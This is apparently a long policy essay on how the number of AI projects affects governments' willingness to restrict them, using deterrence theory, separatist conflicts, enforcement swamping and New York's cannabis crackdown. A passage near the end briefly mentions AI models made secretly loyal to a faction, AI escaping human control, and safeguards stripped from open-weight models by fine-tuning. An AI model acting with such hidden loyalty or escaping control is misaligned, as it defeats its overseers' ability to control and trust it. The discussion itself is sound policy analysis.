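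A reputation for fighting did deter entrants in the experiment. From about the third period, entrants tended to stay out if the defender had never yielded, and they challenged much more often if it had. Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period and more in later ones, whether they faced four entrants or eight. Defenders therefore had good reason to build a reputation, but doubling the number of entrants did not make them more eager to do so.

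Some defenders misunderstood the game, which explains part of the result. Nearly half never tried to build a reputation, and some apparently looked only at the current round. One advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time". Uncommitted defenders fought early entrants more often as they gained experience, but even in the fourth repetition, those facing eight entrants yielded to the first about half the time. More practice might have brought them closer to the theory. However, early fighting also increased among defenders facing four entrants, so it is unclear whether a gap would have opened between the two groups.

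The theory leaves out some of the entrants' motives. An entrant who stayed out earned 95 points while the defender earned 300, and some entrants complained afterwards that the game favoured defenders. Tingley and Walter suggest that some may have challenged early to reduce this inequality, or to expose a weak defender for the benefit of later entrants. A developer could defy a licensing rule because it considers the rule unfair, or to show the rest of the industry whether officials will enforce it.

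A follow-up experiment removed the later entrants. Different participants played only a single round, and uncommitted defenders chose to fight just 8% of the time, which makes it unlikely that participants simply enjoyed fighting. Together, the results for one, four and eight challengers suggest that willingness to fight rises between one challenger and four and then stops rising. Willingness to fight the first challenger may even be lower with eight challengers than with four.

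Other laboratory evidence is mixed. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran the eight-entrant game from which Tingley and Walter took their payoffs. They found that weak defenders often fought early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had not created any committed defenders. But they also rejected several detailed predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model. Bruttel and Glöckner's (2017) review of related experiments describes predatory price-cutting as surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. One early study found none, even under very favourable conditions. Another found some, but later researchers could reproduce the result only with a simpler design.

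The Princeton experiment is unusually relevant because it changed the number of challengers while keeping the harm from each one constant. But its participants were not officials, and Tingley and Walter warn against applying the results directly to state leaders. The experiment also did not test groups of twenty or thirty challengers. Defenders were able to fight every challenger, so the experiment could not show whether having too many to handle would make them reluctant to fight.

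### Do AI projects fit the theory?

Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) applies the theory to separatist movements and argues that governments refuse to negotiate with early challengers to discourage later ones. Scholars dispute how well the separatist record supports her. Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* summarises her four conditions for the theory to apply: repetition, similarity between cases, visibility and incomplete information. Nobody appears to have tested these conditions on AI projects, so applying them there relies on analysis rather than evidence.

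Punishing one project to deter others makes sense only if the government expects further challenges that its response today could affect. If twenty unlicensed projects start at once, no later entrants remain to deter. By the time officials close the first, the other nineteen have already bought chips and hired staff, and finishing may cost them less than starting did. If only one of the nineteen can still be turned back, then with the Princeton payoffs, closing the first project is worthwhile only if it stops that one at least 64% of the time, the same threshold as with two projects in total. Deterrence therefore depends more on how many decisions developers have yet to make than on how many projects are already running.

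An existing developer must still decide whether to train each new model. Kreps and Wilson find that a defender treats one entrant it faces many times the same way as a series of different entrants, provided it knows what the entrant stands to gain. If it does not know, the entrant can also build a reputation for stubbornness, and the two sides play a game of chicken, each holding out for the other to give in. A government might therefore find a company that plans ten more models harder to intimidate than ten newcomers with one model each.

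The theory also assumes that the game continues after the defender yields. An AI project might need to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe or gain a decisive lead, after which there may be no later challenges to prevent. A government that believed this would want to stop the project even if nobody else were watching, so more onlookers would add little to its willingness. Partial deterrence could also be worth much less to a government than to a chain store. If any completed system would be disastrous and one of twenty projects is sure to finish one, deterring the other nineteen achieves nothing. Deterring nineteen helps much more if each project instead carries an independent 5% risk, because it reduces the total risk from 64% to 5%.

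Punishing one project deters other developers only if they think the government would treat them the same way. Closing a small start-up is weak evidence that officials would close a company with large revenues and military contracts, and even weaker evidence that they would sabotage a state programme abroad. In the example of twelve projects at home and eight overseas, a domestic court order might deter the other eleven at home but none of the eight overseas. A published licensing threshold could make cases more comparable, since any developer training a model above it would know that it was in the same legal category as the closed project.

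A punishment deters only those who hear about it. Court orders are usually public, but preventive sabotage may look like an accident, and a state that claims responsibility for it invites retaliation. Even a public measure can be read in different ways. The government withdrew its June 2026 order against Anthropic within three weeks, so another developer could conclude either that the government will act or that it will yield. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single act of yielding destroys a reputation, so deterrence depends heavily on which conclusion developers draw.

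Developers' secrecy also weakens deterrence. In the same model, an entrant comes in whenever its chance of being fought is less than b, its gain from unopposed entry. If b is one half and officials discover only 40% of unlicensed projects, closing all of those will not deter anybody. A reputation for punishment can persuade developers that officials will punish what they find, but it does not help officials find more, and the share they find could fall as the number of projects grows.

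**Incomplete information.** If developers are certain that the government will yield, Selten's argument applies and punishing one of them deters nobody. Some uncertainty is therefore necessary, and this is probably the easiest condition to meet at present. New York, for instance, is unwilling to say how it will treat companies that fail to register, so they can't be sure what will happen. The uncertainty could disappear if a government came to depend so openly on its AI developers that nobody believed it would close one. It could also disappear if a law required officials to close every unlicensed project and courts enforced that duty. Developers would then have reason to hold back even if they hadn't seen another project punished.

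Most of these models assume that the defender stays the same throughout, but an election can bring in a government that is more or less willing to fight than the last, and developers may disregard its predecessor's record. Officials who expect to leave office soon also have less to gain from deterring projects that would start after they have gone. If d in Milgrom and Roberts's formula falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the largest loss at which a fight can be worthwhile falls from the value of deterring nine entrants to the value of deterring one, even if the number of entrants is unlimited and all of them can be deterred.

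## What governments did when separatist challengers were few or many

Separatism is probably the best-studied case of a government facing challengers that can be counted. According to Toft (2012), in *Self Determination Secession and Civil War*, groups seeking autonomy or a state of their own caused about half of all civil wars after 1990, and 22 secessionist wars were under way at the end of 2009. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, list 464 separatist movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012, about a third of them violent at some point. The number of movements varies greatly between countries. In 2012 Russia had 29, India 22, Spain 11 and Azerbaijan one.

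In this comparison, refusing a separatist demand corresponds to restricting an AI project. The theory of reputational deterrence predicts that a government with many potential separatists will refuse more often, because each concession could encourage more groups. The Princeton experiment found no increase in refusals with eight challengers compared with four.

### More groups, fewer concessions

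In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) tested the prediction on separatist movements active between 1956 and 2002. She scored each movement by the largest concession its government ever made to it: 0 for none, 1 for non-territorial reforms such as language rights, 2 for territorial autonomy and 3 for independence. To estimate how many future challengers a government might face, she counted the country's ethnic groups, assuming that any of them might one day demand self-rule.

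Governments of countries with more ethnic groups conceded less to separatists. Walter's ordered probit model gives each movement an underlying score, and a higher score makes a larger concession more likely. Sambanis and colleagues reproduced her main result, in which each additional ethnic group lowers the score by 0.10. A movement with a 50% chance of receiving some concession would have a 46% chance if the country had one more group, 31% with five more and 16% with ten more. The margin of error is wide, and with ten more groups the chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 49%.

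Walter also expected governments to concede less if they stood to lose more valuable land later. She added up the value of the land occupied by all of a country's minorities, and two of her four measures supported the prediction. One extra point of combined strategic value lowered the score by 0.31, about as much as three extra ethnic groups did. When the minorities' combined share of the population was ten percentage points higher, the score was 0.20 lower. Economic and psychological value had no clear effect.

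Refusal also seemed to pay off, since governments that turned down one challenger were significantly less likely to face a second or third.

Walter's model is linear in the number of groups, so adding a nineteenth group changes the score as much as adding a second. The model could show that willingness to refuse rises or falls with the number of challengers, but not that it rises and then falls.

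### Missing movements and missed concessions

Walter's main model covers 86 movements, while Sambanis and colleagues count 450 in nearly the same period. Her movements were more likely to have been violent at some point (63%, compared with 30% of the larger group) and less likely to be in rich countries (12%, compared with 28%). Her source included non-violent movements only if they were still active when its compilers drew up the list. The list would therefore miss a peaceful movement that won concessions early and disbanded, but include one that its government had ignored for decades.

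Walter also overlooked many concessions. She recorded none for the Nagas and Tripuris in India, although India gave them their own states in 1963 and 1972. She recorded none for the Eritreans, who won independence from Ethiopia after its ruler, Mengistu, fell. Of the 51 cases in both datasets, Walter found no concession in 59%, while Sambanis and colleagues found none in only 4%.

Part of this gap comes from Sambanis and colleagues' broader definition of a concession. For example, they count Mexico's 1996 promise of autonomy to the Mayans, although the law that eventually followed gave the Mayans much less. They therefore made a stricter version that counts only concessions a government largely carried out, and counts autonomy only when it transferred substantial power. Under this version, 16% of the shared cases had no concession.

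The table shows how the estimated effect of one more ethnic group changes with the data. A negative number means that governments with more groups conceded less. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2017) report the results without India in a supplement to the article, where they tested how fragile the estimates were.

| Data | Effect on the score | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's original data | −0.10 | Yes |
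| Walter's data without India | −0.05 | No |
| Walter's data with corrected concessions | −0.04 | No |
| Walter's data with corrected concessions, strict version | −0.01 | No |
| New sample of 101 movements | +0.02 | No |
| New sample, strict version | +0.08 | Yes |
| New sample without India | +0.20 | Yes |
| New sample without India, strict version | +0.22 | Yes |

India strongly influences the result about the number of challengers. Walter counts 18 ethnic groups there, more than in any other country she covers, and India accounts for almost a tenth of the movements in her data. Several of her coding errors also concern Indian groups. Because the result depends so much on one country, it is weak evidence of how governments behave in general.

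The new data do not support the claim that governments refuse more when they face more potential challengers. They weakly support the opposite claim. Governments with more groups conceded significantly more when Sambanis and colleagues controlled for national income and other factors, but the effect was not significant without any controls.

Walter's result holds up better when the count covers groups that are already politically active. In her original data, governments still conceded less when they faced more separatist movements or more politically relevant ethnic groups. Sambanis and colleagues advise caution with these counts because a government that refuses every demand may provoke more groups to organise. Refusals could therefore be causing the large number of challengers, rather than the reverse. In the new data, none of the alternative counts produced a significant negative effect.

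Walter's count of ethnic groups avoids most of this problem, but it barely changes over time. For example, it gives Yugoslavia eight groups even after Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia and Bosnia had left. The count therefore only allows comparisons between countries with many groups and countries with few, which may differ in other ways that the models don't account for. The effect of more challengers on a single government remains untested.

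### Challengers who never ask

Even accurate records of concessions can miss groups that were deterred from making demands. Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2015), in *Autonomy, Secession and Conflict*, model a group that can demand autonomy, demand secession or ask for nothing. The government responds, and if it does not fully meet the demand, the group either backs down or fights. Each side considers how the other is likely to react, so a group that expects a refusal may never make a demand.

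Suppose a country has twenty ethnic groups and its government is known to refuse demands whenever it can. That reputation deters the seventeen weak groups from demanding autonomy. The three strong groups demand it and get it, because fighting them would be too damaging. The record would then contain three demands and three concessions, which would make the government look unusually generous. Sambanis and colleagues' positive estimates could partly reflect this kind of selection, though they do not show that it took place.

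Walter's book contrasts Indonesia, which has many ethnic groups but has faced few demands for self-determination, with the Philippines, which has few groups but has faced many such demands. This fits the deterrence explanation, but the contrast would also appear if Indonesian groups simply wanted self-rule less, so it cannot establish that deterrence was the cause.

### Why a line cannot show a turn

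Fitting a straight line to a relation that rises and then falls can make it look as if there is almost no relation. In the earlier invented example, willingness to restrict was 20% with one project, 70% with five and 30% with twenty. The best straight line falls by about 7 percentage points between one project and twenty. If the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the number of projects, the best line instead rises by about 12 points. Neither line shows the peak at five projects.

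Sambanis and colleagues modelled the effect of the number of groups as a straight line in their main analysis. In some checks they used a logarithm instead, reasoning that going from one potential challenger to two may matter more than going from five to six. A logarithm allows the effect of each extra challenger to shrink but not to change direction. Adding the square of the number of groups, or estimating separate effects for countries with few, several and many groups, would allow a change of direction. Their year-by-year analysis includes the square and cube of the time since a movement's last concession, but none of the tests they describe includes the square or cube of the number of groups.

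The new sample weakly suggests that the relationship between the number of ethnic groups and concessions changes direction. With India included, the estimated effect of another group on concessions is close to zero, and without India it is strongly positive. Concessions therefore appear to increase with the number of groups across the other countries but to be lower in India, the most diverse country in the sample. If that pattern were real, willingness to refuse would fall and then rise as the number of groups grew, the reverse of the rising-then-falling curve. But India, with ten movements in the sample, is the only country at the high end, and it may concede less for reasons unrelated to its number of ethnic groups.

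### Do concessions encourage others?

A government has reason to refuse one separatist challenger as a warning to others only if concessions would encourage them. *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (Walter 2006) argues that concessions do encourage other challengers, because ethnic groups consider a government's past concessions when deciding whether to challenge it.

Later studies challenged the reputation theory. Bormann and Savun report that Erika Forsberg (2013) found ethnic groups no more likely to turn to violence after nearby separatists had succeeded. Desirée Nilsson (2010) found no support for the theory in negotiated settlements of wars with several rebel groups. Both tested how concessions affect other challengers, not how the number of challengers affects a government's willingness to concede. Their results are therefore relevant to why governments refuse concessions,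 but cannot show whether willingness has a turning point as the number of challengers changes.

Bormann and Savun tried to reconcile these findings by asking which concessions encourage which groups. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and looked for new territorial civil wars, defined as fighting that killed at least 25 people in a year after two years without combat. They also measured each group's exposure to concessions made to other groups, halving the weight of each concession every three years to reflect fading memories.

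After a government granted one group autonomy, it fought more wars with other groups, but mainly if it had granted the autonomy after fighting. The groups that rebelled had neither autonomy nor a share of central power. When such a group saw another win autonomy by force, its chance of starting a war in the following year rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. The effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Inviting former rebels to share power in the central government had a similar effect, raising the risk among excluded groups by almost two percentage points in the first year.

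The contrast between concessions made before and after fighting is less certain than the overall pattern. For autonomy, the difference was significant only in a more lenient, one-sided test. The pattern also varied by period, with new wars following autonomy concessions mostly before 1990 and power-sharing concessions only after 1990. Forsberg studied 1989 to 2004, which may be why she found no effect.

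In the 1950s, India's government made concessions only to language movements that rejected violence. This led to more demands but no organised armed conflict. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread across the north-east. A rebel leader there said in 1989 that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

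Fighting first and conceding later could be the worst policy for deterrence. Bormann and Savun found a large increase in new wars when a government defeated a rebel group and then granted autonomy anyway. A government might do this to remove the grievances behind the rebellion, but other groups can conclude that even a failed rebellion brings rewards.

These results may help explain why the number of ethnic groups does not reliably predict refusal. If peaceful concessions rarely lead to new wars, a government with twenty groups has little more reason to refuse a peaceful demand than one with two. The government with twenty groups might still fear that conceding would lead to many more peaceful demands, which Bormann and Savun did not measure.

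In the data, ethnic groups were less likely to start new wars in countries with more groups, as Walter's theory predicts. If the model uses the natural logarithm of the number of groups, as is usual, doubling that number cuts each group's odds of starting a war by about four fifths. Groups in diverse countries may hold back because they expect the government to fight, but the estimate does not show what the government would have done. Because the model includes the number of groups only as a logarithm, it also cannot show whether the effect reverses when there are very many groups.

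### Challengers with their own governments

Most of these studies treat every ethnic group as a possible challenger, although a concession to one may set no precedent for another. Ryan Griffiths (2015) argues, in Bormann and Savun's summary, that a secessionist movement's success depends on how many other challengers already have their own administrative units, rather than on the total number of challengers. On this view, a government deciding whether to let one self-governing republic leave would worry about other such republics but not about a minority with no territory of its own.

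Sambanis and colleagues make the same point with an American example. Independence for Puerto Rico, an unincorporated territory, would not necessarily set a precedent for Texas or Alaska, which are states. They also counted each of a country's main administrative regions as a potential challenger, and again found no support for Walter's prediction. But this did not test Griffiths's claim, because the count included regions where nobody was demanding independence.

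Griffiths's argument concerns which challengers to count. It leaves open whether the relation between the number of comparable challengers and refusal is straight, flattening or bent. If a government cares only about comparable challengers, a study that counts all ethnic groups may find no effect even when the number of those challengers has a strong one.

Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2011) studied factions within a single movement rather than separate movements. A movement for Catalan self-rule, for example, may include some organisations that want more autonomy and others that want full independence. Bormann and Savun report that governments often "divide and concede" in response to self-determination movements, which suggests that divided movements receive more concessions. This does not establish that concessions keep rising with each additional faction.

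Cunningham's result need not conflict with Walter's, because adding a faction within a region can make it easier for a government to concede, while adding a region may make the government more cautious. Ten factions representing one region may compete for the same concession, and the government could satisfy much of the population by giving it to the moderate ones. If there are ten separate regions, each may want its own concession.

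### From separatists to AI projects

The evidence on separatists suggests that the total number of AI projects matters less than the number a government considers similar, such as those under the same licensing law. A merger of two companies and the closure of two unrelated foreign programmes would both reduce the total, but they would have different effects on the precedents a government expects to set.

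Bormann and Savun's findings may offer an analogy for the American government's withdrawal of its June 2026 order against Anthropic. The company had complied with the order, so the withdrawal did not reward open defiance. If Anthropic had defied the order and the government had then given in, other developers might have learned a more dangerous lesson. But the findings come from wars between states and rebels, so the analogy is only a reason to examine what happened before a concession.

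A government's behaviour can also affect the number of AI projects, though probably in the opposite way from how it affects the number of separatist groups. Harsh treatment can provoke more minorities to organise, whereas lenient treatment can attract more AI developers. Countries with many projects might therefore restrict them less, even if the number has no effect on officials' willingness to do so. Researchers would need to follow the same government as its number of projects changes, and separate projects that its policies attracted from those that began for other reasons.

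A government can refuse autonomy to thirty peaceful separatist movements by ignoring their demands, which Walter's scale counts as refusal. But unlicensed AI projects continue if the government ignores them, so to stop thirty it has to find and act against each one. A government's willingness to withhold concessions is therefore poor evidence that it would be willing to close many AI projects.

The active measures in Sambanis and colleagues' data are a closer match. They recorded 194 restrictions, mostly cuts in a group's autonomy, in a sample of 106 movements. But their tests of Walter's theory use only concessions, so the tests do not show whether governments imposed more restrictions when they faced more groups.

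Separatist conflicts also move slowly. The average movement lasted 30 years, and those that became violent took more than six years on average to do so. Governments and other groups had time to watch a dispute and change their plans in response. An AI developer may train a model in months, which leaves much less time for a precedent to influence others.

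## When there are too many projects to police

A threat deters developers only if they expect the government to carry it out, and an agency with few inspectors cannot carry out many threats. Suppose an agency can investigate and stop five unlicensed projects a year, and a developer that is stopped loses four times what it gains by breaking the rule. If N developers break the rule and the agency picks targets at random, each has a 5/N chance of being stopped, so its expected penalty is 20/N times the gain.

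| Projects breaking the rule | Chance of being stopped | Expected penalty, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 4 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 20 | 25% | 1 |
| 30 | 17% | 0.67 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

With ten violators, each can expect to lose twice what it gains. Some will stop, which raises the risk for the rest, until nobody breaks the rule. With thirty, each can expect to lose only two thirds of what it gains, so it does best to keep breaking the rule as long as the others do. The same is true for any number of violators above 20.

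Mass compliance would also sustain itself, even among thirty developers, because the agency would be certain to stop a lone violator. With the same agency and penalty, those developers could therefore settle into either mass compliance or mass violation, depending on how many break the rule at the start. But an industry with fewer than twenty developers cannot get stuck in mass violation.

The threshold of 20 is the agency's capacity multiplied by the ratio of penalty to gain, so doubling either one raises the threshold to 40. But if the penalty is smaller than the gain, a developer gains more than it loses by breaking the rule, even when the agency catches everyone. New York's largest fine, $3 million, might be too small to deter a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, unless the developer also fears a court order or losing customers.

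In the entry-deterrence games, the defender could fight every challenger, so adding challengers only meant that more of them saw each fight. When a government can close only a few projects, adding projects also weakens its threat. At the earlier 5% risk per project, closing five out of five removes the whole 22.6% risk. Closing five out of thirty lowers the risk from 78.5% to 72.3%, and the other twenty-five developers have no reason to stop. A government could reasonably decide that such a small reduction isn't worth the political trouble, or it could hire more inspectors. The arithmetic doesn't show which it would choose.

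### Concentrating on a few targets

Criminologists call this problem enforcement swamping. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, illustrates it with 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each commuter faces a 10% chance of a ticket, an expected loss of $3, and has no reason to pay $10. A lone violator, however, is sure to get a ticket. The tipping point is 300 violators, where the expected loss equals the price of parking.

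Four attendants could write 400 tickets a day, which would raise the expected loss to $12 and make legal parking cheaper. As commuters switched, those still parking illegally would face a higher risk of a ticket, and three of the attendants could eventually leave. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) argues that a higher chance of punishment can therefore reduce the total amount of punishment, if offenders respond to the risk.

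An authority with only one parking attendant can still enforce the rules by concentrating on one area at a time. Kleiman's attendant starts at the front of the car park and tickets every illegally parked car there, so commuters who park illegally in the first 100 spaces are certain to lose $30. As they stop, the attendant works further back, until the whole car park is under control. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) illustrates the idea with two people, Al and Bob, and an authority that can punish only one of them. If the authority announces that it will punish Al whenever both break the rule, Al complies. Bob would then be the only violator, so he complies too, and the authority punishes nobody.

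Under this strategy, the agency would publish a ranked list of the thirty unlicensed AI projects and promise to close the first five unless they stopped. Those five would face certain closure and a loss of four times their gain. If they stopped, the agency could use its unspent capacity to threaten the next five. In theory, all thirty would stop at once, because each would expect those above it on the list to comply.

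The best field evidence for this approach comes from tax collection. In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) worked with a district of Lima that could seize money from the bank accounts of only about 400 debtors a month. They randomly divided 13,432 late payers of property tax into two groups. With one group, the district followed its usual practice of threatening most debtors and later seizing money from some. With the other, it gave the 400 highest-ranked debtors a firm deadline, on average six weeks away, and moved others up the list as people paid.

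Over five months the district collected 9.2% more from the second group, or 7.5% more after a correction for a few large payments. The number of seizures was almost identical, at 533 and 531, so the gain came from how the district used its capacity. The improvement was much smaller than the complete compliance the theory predicts. Not everyone paid as soon as it was in their interest, and a low place on the list made debtors slightly less likely to pay.

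A public list of AI projects could have the same side effect, by reassuring developers near the bottom that they had time. With six-week deadlines, working through thirty projects in groups of five would take about eight months. A tax debt can still be collected after that long, but a dangerous training run might have finished by then. The agency would also have to decide whether to start with the most dangerous projects or the easiest to close. A large company with good lawyers could use up most of the agency's capacity.

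Kleiman acknowledges that compliance in the car park could still collapse if all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day. He considers this unlikely because offenders rarely coordinate openly. AI developers could coordinate more easily, since they are fewer, know one another and share trade associations. In the earlier example, however, it would take more than twenty violators to overwhelm the agency, so a dozen determined companies could not do it.

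### Losing control by accident

Firms can also push a regulator past the tipping point without meaning to. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) models an environmental regulator with a fixed budget for prosecutions. The more firms it has to prosecute, the less it can spend on each case, and the smaller the penalty it obtains. As in the car park, full compliance and general violation are both stable outcomes.

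In one numerical example, compliance costs each of 1,000 firms $20,000, and every dollar spent on a prosecution produces a $2 penalty. A budget just above $10,000 is enough to keep all the firms compliant, because it can deter any one of them from breaking the rule alone. Once all 1,000 are violating the rule, the regulator needs more than $10 million to bring them back into compliance. A government that waits until violations are widespread to fund enforcement may therefore be unable to afford it.

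Nyborg and Telle then give each firm a 0.8% chance of breaking the rule by mistake and the regulator a budget of $100,000. The regulator loses control if more than ten firms break the rule in the same period, and the probability of that is 18%. By their formula, the same budget gives a probability of about 0.3% with 500 firms and about 92% with 2,000, at which point general violation is almost inevitable even though every manager intended to comply.

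Warnings can greatly reduce this danger. If a firm receives a warning letter after its first mistake, the regulator has to prosecute only if the firm makes a second mistake in a row. With 1,000 firms, the probability of losing control falls from 18% to practically zero. An AI regulator could use warnings for late reports and missing documents, but they are of little use if the first violation is an uncontrolled release of a dangerous AI model. The calculation also assumes that the regulator inspects every firm, and Nyborg and Telle note that warnings may help less where the main difficulty is detecting violations.

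*Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman 2016) likewise concludes that enforcement has more effect before an illegal market has grown. This follows from the swamping model, in which a given number of inspectors poses a greater threat to each violator when there are ten than when there are a hundred. A subsidiary of the tobacco company Altria, which has an interest in suppressing untaxed cigarettes, funded the research under a contract, though the paper states that the funders had no role in writing it.

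### New York's cannabis shops

New York State legalised recreational cannabis in 2021, and the first licensed sale took place in December 2022. ABC News' *NYC's latest crackdown on illegal weed shops is finally shutting them down* gives an official estimate of about 2,900 unlicensed sellers in New York City in 2024, when the city had around 60 licensed ones.

At first, officials had little power to close the shops. The law left most enforcement to a new state agency, and politicians did not want to make cannabis a crime again after decades of harsh prosecutions. In 2023 state lawmakers expanded the powers to inspect shops, seize products and impose fines, and Manhattan's district attorney sent hundreds of letters to landlords. Most of the shops stayed open while their owners appealed.

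In April 2024, New York State allowed local authorities to padlock an unlicensed cannabis shop before its hearing had finished. The sheriff could already enter without a court order, and New York City began sending out 15 teams a day. By late August, the city had inspected every unlicensed shop it knew of and closed more than 1,000, according to Cannabis Business Times. The total reached 1,298 in December (Lilley, 2024, *Mayor Adams' Operation Padlock To Protect initiative*), and the sheriff said fewer shops were reopening. By the following May, the total was nearly 1,400 (New York City Mayor's Office, 2025).

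The city closed about 1,000 shops in the first four months, 300 in the next three and 100 in the five after that. Enforcement swamping could explain this slowdown, since violators should become scarcer once punishment is likely. But the city may instead have closed the most visible shops first. The closures account for only about half of the estimated 2,900 shops, and the others may have shut on their own, moved out of sight or never existed. The Mayor's Office also had a reason to present its campaign as a success.

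As the shops multiplied, officials appear to have become more willing to restrict them. The state strengthened the law in 2023 and again in 2024, and there is no sign that the number of shops made officials give up. Some had wanted to act long before they could. Gale Brewer, a city councillor, spent two years trying to close an unlicensed shop opposite her office. Counting closures would therefore have understated officials' willingness to act, because they lacked the power to close shops.

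Other things changed along with the number of shops, including complaints from residents, lost tax revenue and pressure from licensed competitors. The reluctance in 2021 also had more to do with past prosecutions than with the number of sellers. The estimate of 2,900 is from near the peak, so it is unclear from this case how many shops it took to change officials' minds. It is one city's experience, and it fits the rising curve better than the other two curves.

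The padlock rule also shows that enforcement capacity depends on legal procedure as well as staff. Each closure took a long time when owners could keep trading during an appeal, but once the sheriff could close shops before disputes were settled, the city closed around 700 within months. The faster process also led to mistakes, and about 100 shops successfully contested their fines, often over missing evidence or faulty paperwork. A law that let officials suspend an AI training run before a full hearing might have a similar effect, although wrongly halting a large developer would do far more damage than wrongly padlocking a shop.

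New York's shops differ from AI projects in ways that probably made officials more willing to act. A shop cannot easily move abroad, and closing it does not give a rival state an advantage. Its sales are also visible from the street, whereas an unlicensed training run may look like any other work in a data centre.

### Keeping the number manageable

Governments can keep enforcement manageable by writing rules that cover fewer projects, such as a compute threshold that exempts everyone below it. By the mid-2025 count, two developers were above 10^26 operations and twelve were above 10^25. The agency that can stop five projects a year could stop the two within a year, but would need more than two years to stop all twelve.

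A threshold reduces the regulator's workload but not necessarily the danger, because a model just below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, can perform almost as well as one far above it. A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as computing power gets cheaper. If about 29 developers pass 10^26 by the end of 2028, as the earlier conversion from model counts suggests, they would exceed the agency's limit of 20. Officials would then have to raise the threshold, increase the penalty or hire more inspectors. Raising the threshold is probably the easiest, but it would exempt models they once considered dangerous enough to regulate.

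Revenue thresholds exempt small companies and are easier for regulators to check than compute thresholds, but they miss well-funded newcomers that have no customers yet.

Registration makes violations easier to prove. The Norwegian pollution inspectors who inspired Nyborg and Telle's model pay close attention to whether firms follow required procedures, partly because annual emissions are hard to verify. Similarly, an official can show that a developer is missing from a register without proving that its AI model is dangerous.

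China has used registration more than most countries. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that are offered to the public and can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a campaign against misuse of AI that included action against unregistered services. A laboratory that trains a powerful model only for its own use could remain outside the system. The register also includes many modest chatbots, so it is a poor count of frontier projects.

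Another approach is to restrict the supply of advanced chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture the most powerful AI processors, so officials can supervise a handful of suppliers instead of many developers. Chip controls also act before a project starts, when it is easiest to stop. However, they do little about chips that developers already own or can rent abroad, and they become less effective as other suppliers appear, as Meituan's claim suggests. Pressure on suppliers may also fall short, as it did in New York, where hundreds of letters to landlords did not close most of the shops.

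### Models that anyone can copy

All these methods depend on officials being able to identify and stop a dangerous model's developer. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and can often remove its safeguards through further training that takes far less compute than the original run. So a single developer may supply thousands of users, most of whom stay well below compute thresholds.

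Shutting down the developer after publication does not delete the copies. The government would have to find everyone who had downloaded the weights, including users abroad, which no agency could do. Within a day, publication can raise the number of possible violators from one to far more than the 20 in the earlier example. A government worried about a particular model therefore has a strong reason to act before release and little reason to punish the developer afterwards, except to deter the next developer.

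New York counts later fine-tuning towards its compute threshold, so its rule covers some developers who build on an existing model, but not someone who downloads weights and runs them unchanged. To estimate the danger from open weights, officials would need to know how many people can use a model to cause serious harm. They can infer almost nothing about that from the number of frontier projects.

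### One project in place of many

The most drastic way to reduce the number of projects is to merge them into one. A compulsory merger is a restriction, since it leaves only one independent project. A single project takes fewer inspectors to supervise and gives thieves fewer security systems to break into. Forethought still thinks that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very uncertain.

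A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It could more easily keep its best systems for its own use, since it would not need to sell them to stay ahead, and its staff could more easily make a model secretly loyal to a person or faction. Forethought worries that these conditions would make a coup more likely. Supporters of a merger could propose legal checks, such as outside audits or a duty to let private companies sell access to the models. Forethought doubts that these checks would hold, because a powerful project could abandon them, whereas competitors restrain one another whether or not they want to.

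It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. The government could give one project its best protection, but that project would be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead require strong security from several companies, which would have good commercial reasons to comply.

A merger could also make the government less willing to restrict the remaining project. Forethought expects a single project to work more closely with the US government than several would, because senior officials have limited time. If the government has also justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing at a dangerous moment may become politically harder, even if the US has a larger lead. The government could stop the only project left with a single order, but officials might be reluctant to do so if they regard it as their own.

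Forethought's estimate depends partly on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. It puts the chance of such a disaster below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and accepts that a higher figure could strengthen the case for merging. It also suggests keeping several projects but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. That would give officials a manageable number of decisions without removing the competitors.

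Critics of licensing object that it protects established companies. Lawyers, audits and safety reports cost a large developer a small share of its revenue but could keep a newcomer out. A company that already has a licence also gains when rivals cannot get one. In New York's cannabis market, strict eligibility rules and long delays kept the number of licensed shops low, and unlicensed sellers met the demand. When the city closed the unlicensed shops, business at one licensed shop in Queens rose by about 35%.

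When established companies support enforcement, a government can become more willing to restrict unlicensed projects, though for reasons unrelated to safety. Their support can also make licensing less effective if so few applicants are approved that many others work without permission. A regulator that wants fewer violators may do better to license careful newcomers quickly than to keep the number of licences small.

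### When restriction changes the count

Restriction lowers the number of projects, so comparing countries or years can mislead. In 2023, New York had many unlicensed shops and few closures. By 2025 a crackdown had reduced the number of shops, and officials had strong powers that they used readily. The difference between the two years might be mistaken for evidence that governments become less willing to act as violators multiply.

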